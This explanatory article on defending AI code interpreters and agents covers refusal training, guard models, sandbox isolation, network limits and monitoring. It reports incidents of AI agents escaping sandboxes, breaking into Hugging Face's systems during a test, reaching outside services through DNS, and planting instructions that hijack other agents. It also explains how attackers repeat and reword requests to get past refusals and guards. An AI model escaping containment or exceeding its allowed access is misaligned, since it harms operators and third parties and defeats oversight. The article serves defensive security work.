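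Escape was the assigned goal in both tests, but not in an incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. Models taking a test of hacking skills exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their sandbox with packages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and switched off the classifiers it uses in its products, so the incident is weak evidence of how a released model would respond to a malicious user. However, the sandbox was a working one with monitoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent gained root on the virtual machine beneath its sandbox on 9 July, and the company detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July.

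## Refusal training, filters and stronger sandboxes

Bhatt and colleagues at Meta consider refusal training secondary to a hardened sandbox. They accept that nobody can guarantee a model will never write malicious code, but they still call refusal training a vital layer of defense.

### The case for refusal, and its cost

Refusal matters most where isolation doesn't help. For example, if an interpreter can send email for honest users, isolation won't stop it from sending phishing email, but the model may recognise the email's purpose from the request and refuse.

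Wan and colleagues expect refusals to delay attackers and give the provider warning, but both effects depend on what the provider does next. An attacker can rephrase a refused request within seconds unless someone notices and closes the account.

Refusals hurt people whose honest requests look like attacks. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of scanning a network for open services, which is sometimes legitimate. Security researchers also attack sandboxes to test them. A model usually can't check whether someone has permission, so it must either refuse some people who have it or help some who lie about it.

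The damage from a missed attack also grows as models gain access to more systems. Anthropic divides the risk from its agents into the likelihood of a failure and the harm it could do, and says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood while the potential harm keeps growing. A refusal rate that is high enough for a chatbot that draws charts may be too low for an agent that can take down an internal service, and Anthropic now routinely grants that level of access.

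### Three hundred attempts

An attacker can get past even a model that refuses 99% of malicious requests by trying repeatedly. If the attempts are independent and the attacker makes one a minute for five hours, the probability that the model complies at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

In practice, the 1% may come from a few prompts that always work, so repeating a failed prompt may be useless. The attacker then has to vary the request, and small variations on one idea tend to fail together, so 300 of them would give less than a 95% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

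The provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after ten attempts, each account gives the attacker only about a 10% chance of success, and making 300 attempts takes thirty accounts. Refusal therefore works better when the provider also monitors usage, but it only makes an attack harder and can't serve as the boundary that protects the host.

### Guard models

A guard model provides a second check. Wan and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe. Meta trained it to detect a new category, "Code Interpreter Abuse". With the guard in place, the Llama 3 models' compliance rate on Meta's interpreter test fell to zero.

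This is weak evidence that the guard would stop a real attacker. Without the guard, Llama 3 405B complied with 1% of the prompts, so the guard had about five answers to catch. A guard that caught 55% of malicious answers would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. The smaller Llama models add some evidence, but they were tested on the same prompts. Meta also produced the test and the training data for the new category, so the two may resemble each other.

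Wan and colleagues expect real attackers to find wording that gets past both the guard and the model, so they do not treat the result as proof of safety either. They call usage monitoring and a secure sandbox the key defenses.

The guard did much worse on Meta's separate test of requests for help with cyberattacks. When it screened both requests and responses, it cut violations by 50.4% for Llama 3 405B and 53.9% for Llama 3 70B, so a guard can miss about half of what gets past a model. Those requests fall under an older category, "Non-violent crimes", so the figures don't measure the interpreter category directly.

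Guards also block harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 caused false refusals for 2% of Meta's borderline but legitimate cybersecurity questions when it screened only responses, and for 10% when it screened requests too. Wan and colleagues don't report how many attacks the guard stopped when it screened only responses, so it is unclear how many more attacks, if any, it stopped by also screening requests. The interpreter test includes no harmless requests, so there is no false refusal rate to compare with its result of zero.

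A guard also needs to check the model's code before it reaches the sandbox. The interpreter runs that code before the user sees a reply, so a guard that checks only the final reply acts too late.

In principle, a guard and a model that refuses can multiply each other's effect. Suppose the model complies with 1% of malicious requests and the guard misses a tenth of those answers. The attacker then succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, and has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, compared with 95% without the guard. But this assumes the two fail independently. Wording that hides an attack from the model will often hide it from the guard too, especially when both come from the same family of models. NVIDIA's security testers report in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that attackers routinely get past safeguards based on prompts or judge models. Their methods include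 gradual manipulation and misdirection through ordinary work, such as installing a malicious software package.

Meta released another classifier, Prompt Guard, to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions. Wan and colleagues found that it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in a set not used in its training, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It caught only 71.4% of indirect injections, the attacks most relevant to coding agents, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

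Even with the better result, if one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, Prompt Guard would raise about 40 false alarms for each real one. A single alarm would be weak evidence of a jailbreak, but an account that triggered dozens in an hour would deserve security staff's attention.

### What each layer of the sandbox stops

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advises against relying on a model's built-in safeguards. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the centre's interim advice of August 2026 is to run every agent in a sandbox. It recommends several layers of isolation because an agent may find and exploit a weakness in one layer.

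The table below matches the main measures to the kinds of abuse they limit.

| Measure | Abuse it mainly limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Few rights and no exposed control interfaces | Container escape, privilege escalation | Flaws in the kernel |
| System-call filter | Container escape, privilege escalation | Flaws in the calls it has to allow |
| gVisor | Container escape | Flaws in gVisor itself |
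| MicroVM | Container escape | Flaws in the hypervisor or in device software |
| Limits on processor, memory, disk and time | Resource exhaustion | Attacks that crash the host |
| Restricted outbound network | Reflected attacks, social engineering | Misuse of approved destinations |
| No stored credentials | Post-exploitation, reflected attacks | Actions that need no credential |
| Disposable sessions | Post-exploitation | Files that leave the session |
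| Prompt patching | Container escape, privilege escalation | Flaws that nobody has fixed |

No single measure covers every category, and many systems lack basic protections. NVIDIA's testers repeatedly found agents with no access control, no limits on outbound traffic, and secrets stored in plain text.

### Keeping code away from the host

The easiest defenses are correcting misconfigurations and removing excess privileges, which an operator can do without new technology. These are two of the four classes of weakness that Marchand and colleagues planted in their escape test. An exposed control interface, like the one OpenAI's o1 model found in 2024, is especially dangerous because an attacker can use it without finding a software flaw.

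A system-call filter blocks the kernel functions that a program doesn't need, so an attacker can't exploit any flaws in them. The filter has to allow more functions for a code interpreter than for software with one fixed job, because the interpreter must run whatever program the model writes.

Both measures leave the sandboxed code in contact with the host's kernel. NVIDIA therefore recommends giving the sandbox a separate kernel, in a microVM or a full virtual machine. OpenAI's virtual machine fits that advice, but the gVisor sandbox behind claude.ai strictly does not. According to Turner, the NCSC describes a scale of isolation that runs from an agent sharing a machine with other work to an agent on dedicated hardware.

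A virtual machine doesn't guarantee containment either. Trail of Bits counts three escapes by GPT 5.6-Cyber, though the first only crashed the host. The second used flaws in a networking library that were still unpatched because the researcher had chosen an older version of Linux for its stability. The third combined a similarly unpatched flaw in the host's kernel with three previously unknown flaws, which no available update would have fixed.

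Some layers of defense held. The model found a way to misuse the host's printing service, but a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can access blocked the ones it needed. The model also found a flaw in the code that draws the virtual machine's screen, but couldn't use it because the researcher had switched the display off. Both cases support the advice to restrict what every program can access and to remove every feature that a task doesn't need.

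Trail of Bits also tried the model against Firecracker, microVM software designed to expose as little code as possible to attack. The model crashed the host but did not escape. The author thinks it might have escaped with more time, but calls Firecracker a substantially harder target. For a provider with many customers on one machine, the crash alone would be a serious outage, and limits on processor time and memory would not have prevented it. The latest version of Linux already had fixes for the flaws behind the crash.

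Limiting session length also helps, since the model took about twelve hours to find its final escape. However, an attacker can develop an exploit elsewhere and run the finished version in the sandbox.

### Network access and credentials

The NCSC's default is to block all network traffic and then allow only what the task requires. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists its four levels:

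1. The agent has unrestricted internet access.
2. The agent can reach only approved destinations.
3. The agent can reach only the service that runs the model.
4. The agent has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

A hosted interpreter's sandbox can be stricter than a coding agent's with few drawbacks, because the model runs outside it and only the model's code enters. The sandbox therefore needs no network connection, even to the model. Anthropic's hosted tool works this way.

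Agents that read private data can still leak it at level 2, which Heaton argues "closes the leak route". The attack on Claude Cowork had already sent files out through an approved address, and in October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed another way around a list of approved addresses. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that AIR found it in Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation. The sandboxed program presents a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While checking the certificate, that server contacts the attacker's server and passes data along. The sandbox's own traffic looks normal because it never connects to the attacker.

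AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to work out a fix. The flaw lets data out of the sandbox but not running code, although the article's title calls it a path to escape. A malicious user would gain little by extracting files they had uploaded themselves. The flaw is more useful to a third party who has injected instructions into someone else's session, or to anyone who finds a provider's credentials in the sandbox.

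Sandboxes can also leak through services so basic that operators forget to restrict them. Green (2026) mentions in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training of an internal model in September after an agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox limits the damage a leak can do. Turner and NVIDIA both describe a way for a program to use a service that requires credentials without holding them. The program sends its request without the key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key. Malicious code in the sandbox can't steal the key, but it can still make any request that the proxy accepts, so the key should have few permissions and expire soon.

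NVIDIA also recommends asking the user to approve each action that breaks the sandbox's normal rules, and considers a single approval for all later actions inadequate. This protects an honest developer from injected instructions, but does not help on a hosted service where the user is the attacker.

### Monitoring and shutdown

Operators need a way to notice when these layers fail. The NCSC advises keeping the agent's transcripts together with records of the sandbox's network traffic, in a form that nobody can alter. It also says operators should be able to halt an agent immediately. Turner explains that this may mean cutting off the agent's network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the program. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds that operators should test their shutdown procedures in advance. The guidance covers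 only test environments, but this advice applies just as well to a public interpreter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments, though no malicious user had asked them to. Green's account of the OpenAI case shows that records help little if nobody acts on them. An internal team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board in late May but did nothing. The company intervened in early July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. It then rebuilt the server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

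### When sandboxes share something

Disposable sessions work well against post-exploitation because a malicious background process ends with the session, but they don't protect against files that have already left the sandbox. If sandboxed code writes a script to a shared project folder and a program on the host later runs it, the attacker's code runs on the host without having to break out of the sandbox. Coding agents are the most exposed because they usually work in the same folder as the developer. Programs on the host should treat files from the sandbox as untrusted.

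Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes a related problem in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green calls a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next one "the two halves of a worm". Email, Slack or shared documents could replace the package store. Green adds that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

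The example is a good argument against relying on isolation alone, because the attack could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed. How far the argument applies depends on what the sandboxes share. A hosted interpreter with no network, private storage and a fresh environment for each session offers no obvious path from one customer to another. A personal assistant that reads and sends email has such a path by design, and a stronger virtual machine would not close it.
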